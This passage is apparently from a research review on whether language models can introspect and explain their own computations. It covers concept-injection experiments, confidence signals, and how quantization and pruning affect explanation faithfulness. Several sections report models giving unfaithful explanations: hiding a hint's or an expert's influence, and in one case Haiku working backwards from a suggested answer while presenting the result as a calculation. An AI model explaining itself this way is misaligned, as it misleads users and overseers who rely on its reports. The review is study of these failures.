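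Trained denial is a serious confound for lesion studies. A model might seem to gain self-knowledge if compression weakened its habit of denial, or to lose self-knowledge if compression strengthened the habit and only made the model less willing to report what it knew. Clinicians face a related problem with paralysed patients, some of whom say they are not paralysed but stay in bed.

### Reporting whether and reporting where

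In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task that is easier to score. They showed a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to answer with the affected word's label or "none". The researchers considered only the first token of the answer, so the model could not pick up clues from its own earlier text, and nobody had to interpret a long reply.

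Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B identified the right word on 54%, 44% and 66% of trials with an injection. Guessing among the ten words would give 10%. On trials without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time.

Zou and colleagues then identified two groups of attention heads. "Gate heads", in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports a change. The researchers found them by training a program to choose the 32 heads (2.8% to 4.2% of the total, depending on the model) that most increased or most reduced such reports. "Router heads", in a single later layer, affect which word the model picks. Each model has only one or two of them.

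To test the groups, the researchers patched the heads' outputs between injected runs and clean runs, which had no injection. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the words.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Injected run: model answers "none"** | | | |
| Nothing patched | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Gate heads from a clean run | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
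| Gate heads from a clean run, router heads from an injected run | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| **Clean run: model reports a change** | | | |
| Nothing patched | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Gate heads from an injected run | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

Restoring the gate heads to their clean state made the models miss most injections, even when the router heads still carried information about the location. In another test, the researchers started with a clean run and inserted the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at a different word. The models named the router heads' word on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on only 3% to 5%.

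The division is imperfect, since the router heads also had some effect on whether the models reported anything. The success rates are a poor guide to performance on typical concepts, because Zou and colleagues screened the vocabulary for the 300 that each model located best.

They also asked why some concepts are easier to locate than others. Easy concepts changed the signals reaching the gate heads only slightly more than hard ones (1.08 to 1.22 times as much, by one measure). But the gate heads' queries, which determine what a head picks up from earlier positions, matched the changes from easy concepts better than those from hard ones (1.20 to 1.80 times). Damage might therefore stop a model from reporting a disturbance by changing how its gate heads read the signal, even if the signal remained intact.

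The gates that Macar and colleagues found are MLP features, unlike these gate heads, and removing whole layers of attention in that study had little effect on detection. The tasks may explain the difference. Zou and colleagues disturbed a single earlier word, so attention had to carry information about the disturbance to the position where the model answered. In Lindsey's design, the injection continues through the reply, so the disturbance is already present there. If this is right, the components a lesion would have to hit depend on the question, and it would be a mistake to look for one part of the network that handles self-report in general.

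### Where stated confidence comes from

Confidence is a more ordinary kind of self-report, and researchers can study it without planting a strange state in the network. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model computes its confidence only when someone asks for it, by looking back at the question and answer, or forms an estimate as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves it later.

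The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it had produced earlier, then asked it to rate its confidence. Its ratings were moderately informative, with a type-2 AUROC of 0.71. The analysis focused on two positions in the text, the line break right after the answer and the colon right before the rating. Attention cannot use later text, so when the model processes the line break, it has no information that a request for confidence is coming.

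When Kumaran and colleagues changed the activation at the line break by adding a pattern typical of high or low confidence, the rating nevertheless rose or fell. The effect was greatest in layers 21 to 25. The same kind of change at the colon had the greatest effect in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the estimate forms after the answer and moves to the colon later.

Changing the activation at the line break might also affect the confidence rating by altering what the network represents about the answer. To check this, the researchers transplanted the line-break activation from one question to another. Activations from low-confidence questions lowered the ratings of high-confidence ones, and transplants in the other direction raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Transplants between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the activation seems to represent confidence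 itself.

Blocking attention between positions showed that the model drew on an earlier estimate of its confidence rather than working one out afresh when asked. With a short prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did.

The estimate also reflects more than the probability of each word in the answer. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activation explained up to 38%. Changes at the position where the model began its answer did not affect the rating. Gemma seems to evaluate its answer in a partly separate step, which researchers would need in order to disrupt the evaluation alone.

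These experiments come close to reproducing the purely metacognitive loss in Fleming and colleagues' patients. But the answer stayed the same because the researchers had put it in the prompt, not because the network's ability to answer had survived damage. They also changed activations at only one position, whereas pruning or quantization changes the weights used at every position. Permanently damaging layers 21 to 25 could easily affect the answers too. Kumaran and colleagues have shown that confidence is separate in time from the answer, but not that it uses separate weights.

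Replacing the line-break activation with an average one only partly disrupted Gemma's ratings. The same replacement had little visible effect in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning first, apparently because the reasoning text held the same information. A model with several copies of its confidence estimate could lose one and still give sensible ratings.

### When familiarity switches off "I can't answer"

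Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether the model answers a question. Features that lead the model to say it cannot answer are active by default. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and things suppress these default features, and the model answers.

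Haiku normally declined to answer questions about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When researchers activated the "known" features, it consistently claimed that Batkin played chess. Anthropic suggests that the same error can happen naturally when a model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. The familiar name would turn off its default refusal, and the model would give a plausible answer in place of the facts it lacks.

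Schnider's confabulating patients made similar errors on his repeated picture test. Like Haiku, they treated familiarity as evidence for something it did not establish. But their reality filter was apparently broken, while Haiku's check was undamaged and relied on a cue that is usually good enough.

A model with damaged "can't answer" features would resemble the patients more closely. It should answer questions about strangers as readily as questions about celebrities, and its score on Hirstein's index of confabulation should rise. Damage to the "known" features should instead make the model decline questions it could have answered. Its knowledge might be intact in both cases, but an ordinary test would appear to show a loss of knowledge in the second, because it would mark every "I can't answer" as a failure.

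### Self-knowledge or anomaly detection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the injection experiments show introspection. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that detected only that its state was unusual would therefore get the same score as one that monitored its own activations.

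To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done reasonably well on the original test, often reported an injection in these trials. The researchers then let the models choose between changed text, changed activations and no change. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting changed activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had changed. Gemma 3 27B also did well on the original test and failed the harder one.

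This is good evidence that the models don't identify where a disturbance came from. It is weaker evidence that they fail to monitor their own states, because the odd prompt also changes their activations. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without identifying what caused them. They argue more broadly that accurate reports cannot settle whether a system introspects. Few people would call it introspection if a simple rule printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed some threshold, even though the reports would be accurate.

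Researchers have raised a different objection to experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. In one experiment, the labels described how strongly a model held to a learned fact when the prompt contradicted it. The models chose the right one of three labels 42% to 54% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% to 57% of the time. The models could therefore have succeeded without any access to their own states. This objection does not apply to concept injection, where the text is the same whether or not researchers inject a concept.

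Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations can be introspection, as long as it meets Lindsey's criteria. They also argue that their models were not detecting just any anomaly. When the researchers injected random patterns of the same size as the concepts, the models reported a change about as rarely as they did with no injection. But this comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers had chosen concepts that were easy to locate and had not selected the random patterns.

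Other results suggest that models can notice random patterns. Claude Opus 4.1 detected 9 out of 100 random patterns in Lindsey's study, though they had to be stronger than the concepts. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one. Half of the injections were concepts and half were random patterns, and the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even if it located every concept, it must also have located about 79% of the random patterns. However, it had to choose a sentence, whereas the models that Zou and colleagues tested could answer "none".

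Macar and colleagues address a different worry, that some injections happen to push the model towards "yes". If a single direction in its activations did this, reversing an injection should push it towards "no". Yet for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the researchers added the difference between the two concepts and when they subtracted it. So the mechanism is more complicated than a bias towards "yes". But Macar and colleagues also describe the mechanism as anomaly detection, so Singh and colleagues seem to be right about what the models detect. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call this detection introspection.

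Rubin and colleagues also show that the information is easy to find. They trained a probe to identify the disturbed sentence from OLMo's activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. Disturbances evidently leave traces that spread through even an untrained network, and the model learns to report them during training. Damage to this learned step could stop the report while leaving the information intact, which is encouraging for anyone looking for a selective lesion. But because the traces are so easy to find, success at this task is weak evidence that a model can report anything less obvious.

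The components that report injections may not also report natural states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the activity of a single artificial neuron. After ordinary training, the reports were faithful, in that they matched the neuron's natural activity well. But they were not grounded in that activity, because the models had learned to estimate it from other signals that usually accompany it. When the researchers replaced the neuron's activity with another value, the reports often failed to follow, especially for neurons in late layers.

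Including replaced values in the training largely fixed this. In the resulting models, the attention heads that carried natural values partly overlapped with those that carried replaced values. A lesion could therefore impair a model's reports of injected states more than its reports of natural ones, or the reverse, and we could not tell which from an injection test alone.

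## Does a model's explanation draw on what caused its answer?

Reporting an injected concept is a much narrower skill than explaining an ordinary answer. The split-brain patient P.S. could not give the real reason for choosing a shovel because surgery had cut the connection that would have carried that information to the speaking half of his brain. A language model, even when undamaged, may never have had a comparable connection between what causes its answers and how it explains them, in which case damage could not break it.

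### Adding one way and describing another

The best-known mismatch of this kind comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. The model said that it carried the 1, but Anthropic's researchers traced its steps and found two different paths. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest such number to 92 is 95. The researchers found the same two paths behind the model's answer in the conversation where it described carrying the 1.

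This is only one sum, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so it could have missed some carrying. Later work on another model makes the parallel paths more credible, though it did not test self-reports. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B adds using several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 5, 15 and 95 share one position, so that circle gives only the last digit. The circles identify the sum only in combination.

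Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carrying inside Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Probes could detect from its activations whether a column of digits received a carry. Dalton then replaced some of those activations with ones from a problem that had the opposite carry. In 64 attempts, this never changed the answer the way a different carry should. A more flexible method, which learns what part of an activation to swap, worked at most 12.5% of the time. The activations evidently contained information about carries, but Dalton could not show that the model used it.

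Carry steps that the model wrote out before answering did affect its later predictions. When Dalton blocked attention to those steps, the fully trained model's predictions changed more than when Dalton blocked attention to random text. "I carried the 1" may therefore be accurate when a model writes out the carry first, but false when it answers immediately and explains afterwards.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that this asks for the wrong kind of explanation. Someone who asks a model why it gave an answer may want a justification, not a record of its activations, and people mostly give justifications too. Carrying the 1 does show why the sum is 95. This defence is reasonable when Haiku is teaching someone maths, but its reply read as an account of what it had done, and an engineer who relied on it to trace a wrong sum would look in the wrong place. The defence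 is also much weaker when the answer depended on something the justification leaves out.

### Hints that models don't mention

Nisbett and Wilson planted causes, such as the position of a pair of stockings, and checked whether people mentioned them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar experiments on language models. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on later questions where it was wrong, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

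In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put a hint suggesting an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate how unfaithful a model's reasoning is. An explanation can omit the hint and still describe other steps that contributed to the answer.

Researchers can sometimes see which steps contributed to a model's answer, and the same model can explain some answers faithfully and others unfaithfully. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found that it had worked out the square root of 64 internally, as its written reasoning indicated. Another problem involved the cosine of a large number, which Haiku cannot easily calculate. The prompt suggested that the final answer was 4, so Haiku worked backwards to an intermediate value, 0.8, that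 would produce a 4, and presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) comes closer to the chicken-claw trial, because the hidden cause of the model's answer never appeared in the text. The researchers found that a probe could often read a model's final answer from its activations before the model had written any reasoning. They then pushed the activations towards a wrong answer. Some of the resulting reasoning supported that answer with false premises, and some used true premises that didn't support it. Often the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them either, which made many of these explanations less coherent than P.S.'s story about the chicken shed.

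### An expert's opinion

In these experiments, the models wrote their reasoning before answering, whereas P.S. explained a choice he had already made. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested language models in the same order as P.S., asking for an explanation after the answer. The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Eftekharizadeh ran each question with and without a sentence saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. The comparison was needed because models sometimes pick the wrong option anyway. A separate prompt then asked the model why it had chosen the expert's option.

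| Model | Increase in answers matching the expert's | Explanations that credited the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

The expert's opinion had a large effect on the answers, but the explanations almost never mentioned it. Qwen3-8B was a partial exception, mentioning the expert in 16.7% of explanations when it had not followed the opinion, but in only 3.1% when it had.

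The rates might be somewhat higher in ordinary use, because Eftekharizadeh cut each explanation off after 48 tokens. A careful search found eight mentions that the automatic count had missed, and in seven of them the explanation stopped just before naming the expert. The models were also small, and Eftekharizadeh had turned off the Qwen models' option to reason first.

P.S.'s left hemisphere had never received the snow scene, whereas the expert's sentence was still in the prompt when the models wrote their explanations. In this respect the models are more like Nisbett and Wilson's students, who had memorised the word pairs that influenced their answers but rarely cited those pairs as a reason.

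### Looking for the expert inside the explanation

The network might use the expert's opinion to produce an explanation that never mentions the expert, and readers cannot tell from the text alone whether it did. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for the opinion's influence inside the network in three ways. Each produced a result that could have been mistaken for evidence of that influence.

The first way was to look for a few components that accounted for most of the opinion's effect on the explanation. The leading components accounted for more of it than randomly chosen ones of the same kind, but not by the margin set in advance. Components that matter for writing any fluent text could produce the same pattern.

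The second was activation patching. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which Qwen3-1.7B answered into the run in which it explained, and the explanation's first-word probabilities shifted by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. So inserting another run's activations changed the explanation by about the same amount whichever option the expert had named. Part of the shift came from a mistake in aligning the two texts. After Eftekharizadeh corrected it, the difference between the shifts for the two expert opinions was indistinguishable from zero.

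In the third and most precise test, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that recorded which option the expert had named, fitting it on some questions and checking it on others. The direction predicted 94% to 97% of the variation in how activations changed when the expert named a different option, so the network contained the information.

Eftekharizadeh then erased this direction at the point where the model gives its answer and measured how much the first-word probabilities changed. A score of 1 would mean that erasing the direction changed them as much as giving the expert a different opinion. Erasing it had no detectable effect in Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3.2-3B, the score was 0.0028, a tiny but statistically clear effect.

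To check whether even this small effect came from the expert's opinion, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels, so that a question on which the expert had named B might be labelled D, and then fitted another direction. The new direction could no longer represent what the expert had said, but erasing it had 61% to 76% as much effect as erasing the original. Most of the apparent evidence therefore came from the fitting procedure. A more common control, a random direction that matches the general spread of the activations, would not have revealed this, because erasing the original direction had a clearly larger effect than erasing the random one.

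The fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass one version of the test, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the expert's choice instead of erasing it. But the real edit was about three times as large as the edit with scrambled labels and about twelve times as large as the random one, so its larger effect may have been due to its size.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that access to the cause is "not established", a much weaker claim than that it is absent. The edits changed one position in one early layer, chosen because the expert's option was easiest to read there, not because the explanation was known to depend on it. The explanation could also have drawn directly on the expert's sentence in the prompt, or on a pattern spread across several positions. The results are also harder to interpret because changing the expert's opinion changed whether the expert agreed with the answer. Another problem is that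 a model that had resisted the opinion still had to explain the expert's option as though it had chosen it, much like the people who defended photographs they had rejected.

The finding about the explanations' content is strong, at least for these models. The internal tests are most useful as a warning for studies that compare a model before and after damage. A researcher could easily mistake a generic effect of editing activations for a link between answer and explanation, and then report that the damage had weakened that link.

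### A skill that develops before its report

Atkinson and colleagues studied a case in which a model's reports do seem to become grounded in what causes its choices. Their model, Qwen3-32B, learned to make choices for invented characters well before it could report the preferences behind those choices. The researchers compared an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), which chose well but reported poorly, with a later one that did both well.

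Each character has a random weight from −100 to 100 for each of five attributes. Each weight is multiplied by how far along the attribute's range an option lies, and the option's score is the sum of the results. Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −100 and capacity a weight of 40. A washing machine 30% of the way up the noise range and 50% of the way up the capacity range scores −30 + 20 = −10. A second machine, at 60% for noise and 90% for capacity, scores −60 + 36 = −24. If the machines are otherwise equal, the model should choose the first. Because the weights are random, the model cannot report them correctly by relying on what people usually want.

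Before this training, most of the models reported their weights moderately well, perhaps because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Learning arbitrary preferences made their reports worse. All five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but only the largest began to recover its earlier accuracy in reporting. After training, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of what their choices showed, and nobody has fully explained why.

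The early collapse also depended on how the researchers asked for the reports. When they let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. The model may have inferred its weights by working through hypothetical choices, as an observer could. The researchers ran this check only once, but it suggests that a model can give accurate self-reports after reasoning even when its immediate ones are wrong.

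### Where the preference is stored

Atkinson and colleagues had left the model's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, in every layer. To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, they removed these extra weights one layer at a time, which undid what the model had learned there. The later checkpoint's choices and reports responded to removals five or six layers earlier in the network than the first checkpoint's did, so the preferences seemed to have moved towards the start.

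They then tested whether the location of learning matters by varying which layers they trained in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. When they trained all 40 layers, the model's reports were poor. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, it still learned to choose well, and its reports were much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, its reports were unrelated or opposed to its choices. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because the researchers controlled which layers could change.

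Their suggested explanation is that the machinery for putting preferences into words already exists partway through the network. During a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a preference must enter early to affect both the choice and the report. If it enters after that machinery, it can still affect the choice but not the report.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of this shared storage that does not require reading the report. They taught new characters to the early and late checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model, using a separate small adapter for each character. This gave 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair had learned the same preferences from the same data and chose about equally well, but only the one built on the late checkpoint reported faithfully.

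The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. Attribution similarity measures how alike the two sets of scores are, with 1 meaning the same pattern and 0 meaning unrelated patterns. It averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

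A further test supported these estimates. The researchers switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other task. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

Attribution similarity scores for the faithful and unfaithful models overlap, so they cannot yet be used to decide whether to trust a particular model. All the faithful models were also built on one checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on another, so some other difference between the checkpoints might contribute. Within the early checkpoint alone, reports were more faithful for characters with higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.2. A partial replication in Gemma-4, a different family of models, again found the preferences in early layers when reports were faithful, but did not find the delay between learning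 to choose and learning to report.

### Which lesions would separate skill from report?

The early checkpoint had learned the preferences in a place that its reports did not draw on, and had not lost any self-knowledge. But the layer results suggest what different lesions would do. In a faithful model, destroying the preferences around layer 38 should impair both choices and reports. Berti and colleagues similarly proposed that, in paralysis, the network that programs a movement may also monitor it. To impair the reports but not the choices, a lesion would have to damage machinery that only the reports use, which Atkinson and colleagues have not isolated.

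In an unfaithful model, damage around layer 49 should impair the choices but leave the reports mostly unchanged. Even a clean separation like this would tell us little about losing self-knowledge, because the reports were poor to begin with. An ungrounded explanation can survive damage well because it never depended on the damaged part. For example, if someone damaged Haiku's two paths for addition, it would probably get sums wrong but still describe how to carry the 1.

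Engineers often retrain a pruned model to restore its scores, but this might harm its self-reports more than the pruning did. If the retraining mostly changes late layers, the experiments with Qwen3-14B suggest that a lost skill could come back in a form the model cannot report, even though its benchmark scores recover. This is speculative, since Atkinson and colleagues taught models new preferences rather than repairing old ones. It would be easy to test by retraining early layers in one copy of a pruned model and late layers in another.

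### Training models to explain themselves

A model that gives unfaithful explanations may still be capable of better ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this skill in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a model to find out what affected its output, then trained a copy of it to predict the results.

In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to say whether the hint changed the answer and what the answer would be without it. In another, the researchers patched activations between prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict what the patched model would output. The table shows how often the explainer got both parts of the explanation exactly right.

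| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Effect of a hint | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

The untrained model reported that the hint had changed the answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions on which it did so about half the time. Its low score therefore largely reflects a tendency to deny being influenced, much like that of the shoppers who denied that position had mattered. Training corrected this, and it worked better when Qwen explained itself than when Llama explained Qwen. Li and colleagues take this difference as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can.

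The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to those of the model being explained, rather than from being the same model. In a third task, explainers described what particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the same model, scored 77. On the hint task, a copy of Qwen could also do well by working out how it would answer without the hint, which requires no record of how the original reached its answer. That ability would still be useful, but it is closer to knowing how one usually answers than to remembering how one reached a particular answer.

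Self-explanation also took much less data. With 0.8% of the training examples for the third task, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen3-8B. Developers might therefore be able to teach a model to describe itself with fairly little training data.

In all these experiments, though, the explainer describes a frozen copy of the model from before the explanation training. If engineers later compress the model, its learned explanations might reflect the change or might still describe the old network. R, the man with extensive brain damage and severe amnesia, similarly insisted that he could still smell after he had lost the ability.

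## When a network is damaged, do its explanations fail before its skills?

Training mostly rewards a language model for good answers and shapes its explanations less directly. For this reason, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, suspected that quantization would make a model's explanations less faithful. They found a modest decline, but the models' answers also got worse, and the explanations did not clearly decline more than the answers. Studies of pruned models and small artificial agents report sharper contrasts between skill and explanation, though most of these have other possible causes.

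### Explanations from quantized models

Wang and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models and four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the originals with 28 versions compressed to 4-bit or 8-bit weights using three common methods (GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes).

The models gave two kinds of explanation. For some questions, they reasoned step by step before answering. For others, they had to edit a text slightly so that their own answer would change, for example by making a positive film review negative. Each edit is in effect a prediction of how the model will answer, and researchers can check it by giving the model the edited text.

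On average, compression lowered the quality of explanations by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%. Quality included how closely an explanation resembled a human-written one. Another 48 people rated explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence, and Wang and colleagues reported that these ratings fell by up to 8.5%. In the individual ratings, the drop appears larger for the edited texts, whose average trustworthiness fell from 3.90 to 3.16.

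People's ratings measure the explanations' plausibility, not their faithfulness, but people noticed something that automated ratings missed. Wang and colleagues had three other language models rate the same explanations, and the models' ratings had no statistically significant correlation with people's.

The edits lost little accuracy as self-predictions. The share that changed the model's answer fell by 1.5% on average. It rose slightly for pairs of sentences and news articles, and fell by about 3 percentage points for film reviews.

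Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the step-by-step explanations in two ways. The first, a hint test like those Turpin and colleagues used, counts an explanation as unfaithful if a hint changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint. The second, CC-SHAP, compares the words in the question that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Its scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the answer and the explanation depended on more similar words.

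### Did the explanations suffer more than the answers?

Wang and colleagues reported accuracy on two of the datasets they used to test step-by-step explanations. In eSNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In HealthFC, it judges health claims. The table shows the average change across the compressed models, in percentage points.

| | eSNLI: accuracy | eSNLI: faithfulness on hint test | HealthFC: accuracy | HealthFC: faithfulness on hint test |
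|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 compressed models | −0.8 | −3.0 | −4.1 | −3.9 |
| Without one version of Qwen2.5-14B | −1.1 | −1.4 | −3.9 | −2.4 |

Faithfulness seems to have fallen more than accuracy on eSNLI, but most of the difference comes from one model, the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B. Its faithfulness fell from 90.0% to 41.8%, while its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 78.5%. Without this model, the two changes are about the same size on eSNLI, and accuracy fell more than faithfulness on HealthFC.

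The averages also hide large differences between models. These four examples are all from HealthFC.

| Compressed model | Accuracy | Faithfulness on hint test | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, 4-bit GPTQ | 59.4% → 63.1% | 84.3% → 68.0% | 0.75 → 0.58 |
| Llama3-8B, 4-bit bitsandbytes | 59.4% → 39.4% | 84.3% → 64.0% | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit bitsandbytes | 51.4% → 36.6% | 93.4% → 91.1% | 0.77 → 0.77 |
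| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit GPTQ | 45.1% → 36.6% | 94.3% → 49.4% | 0.80 → 0.90 |

The GPTQ version of Llama3-8B comes closest to losing self-knowledge while keeping a skill, because both measures of faithfulness fell and accuracy did not. Qwen2.5-7B shows the reverse, with all five compressed versions losing 12 to 15 points of accuracy on HealthFC but none losing more than 2.3 points of faithfulness. These few cases, picked from 28 models, are only weak evidence of a double dissociation. Compressing Llama3-8B to 4 bits by another method cut accuracy and faithfulness on the hint test by 20 points each.

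The hint test also has a weakness that matters for damaged models, because a model that ignores a hint passes whatever explanation it gives. A model's score can therefore fall because it follows hints more often, even if it is no less likely to disclose their influence. This could have happened to Qwen2.5-14B, since its CC-SHAP score improved while its hint test score collapsed. The collapse may also be specific to that compressed file, because the same compression method barely affected the larger Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B shows the opposite risk. After compression, it did only slightly better on HealthFC than random guessing among the three possible answers, yet more than 90% of its explanations still counted as faithful.

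On average, compression changed 8.5% of explanations from faithful to unfaithful on the hint test, and 4.7% from unfaithful to faithful. Changes in accuracy were only weakly correlated with changes in explanation quality, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.13 for each model and dataset. Explanations did not degrade more than answers overall, but an engineer who checked only a compressed model's accuracy would learn little about its explanations.

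The step-by-step explanations came before the answers and may have helped produce them, so damage to the reasoning could also damage the answers. A closer parallel to the split-brain cases would be to ask a compressed model to explain an answer after giving it, as Eftekharizadeh did with undamaged models. Wang and colleagues did not run that test, and the other damage studies described below did not include it either.

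### Removing attention layers

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, which can remove much larger pieces of a network. They removed the attention heads from up to 16 layers in five models with 32 or 36 layers each, going one layer at a time and starting where attention changed the activations least. They left the MLPs in place.

They measured the faithfulness of explanations produced by LIME and Kernel SHAP, two standard tools that estimate how much each word of a text contributed to a model's answer. The tools hide different words and record how the model's confidence in its answer changes, so the explanations don't draw on anything the model writes about itself. If they become less faithful, the model has become harder for these tools to explain, but its self-reports may or may not have changed.

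Tropeano and colleagues scored the explanations in two ways:

comprehensiveness = confidence with all the words − confidence without the most important words

sufficiency = confidence with all the words − confidence with only the most important words

Suppose a model is 90% confident that "a dull, lifeless film" is a negative review, and LIME picks out "dull" and "lifeless" as the most important words. If the model's confidence falls to 50% when those words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.40. A higher score is better because it means the prediction depended more on the chosen words. If the model's confidence is 85% when it sees only those two words, sufficiency is 0.05. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means the chosen words were nearly enough by themselves. In the study, each score is an average over five cut-offs, from the top 10% of words to the top 50%.

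The researchers also measured calibration error, which is how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. If a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

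Removing attention from up to eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Faithfulness and calibration often got worse, sometimes with little change in accuracy, but this depended heavily on the task. When models judged the sentiment of a text, Tropeano and colleagues found 24 of 30 combinations of model, dataset and tool in which faithfulness swung up and down in ways that accuracy did not. They found none in 30 combinations for multiple-choice questions, where faithfulness and accuracy both generally declined as they removed attention from more layers.

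The researchers think answer length may explain the difference. In the sentiment tasks, the answer is a short label such as "positive", so a small disturbance to one or two tokens can change the model's confidence a lot. In longer answers, the disturbances partly cancel out. If this is right, some of the instability comes from the format of the task and reveals little about how the model uses the text.

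The words that LIME highlighted still looked sensible even when faithfulness changed. Four people marked the words they considered relevant in a small sample of texts from each dataset. The highlighted words matched theirs about as well after pruning as before, with only a slight decline as more layers were removed. Someone reading the explanations would therefore have had little reason to suspect that they now fitted the model less well. This is the study's most useful parallel with confabulation, although a tool, not the model, produced the explanations.

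### When removing one layer changes everything

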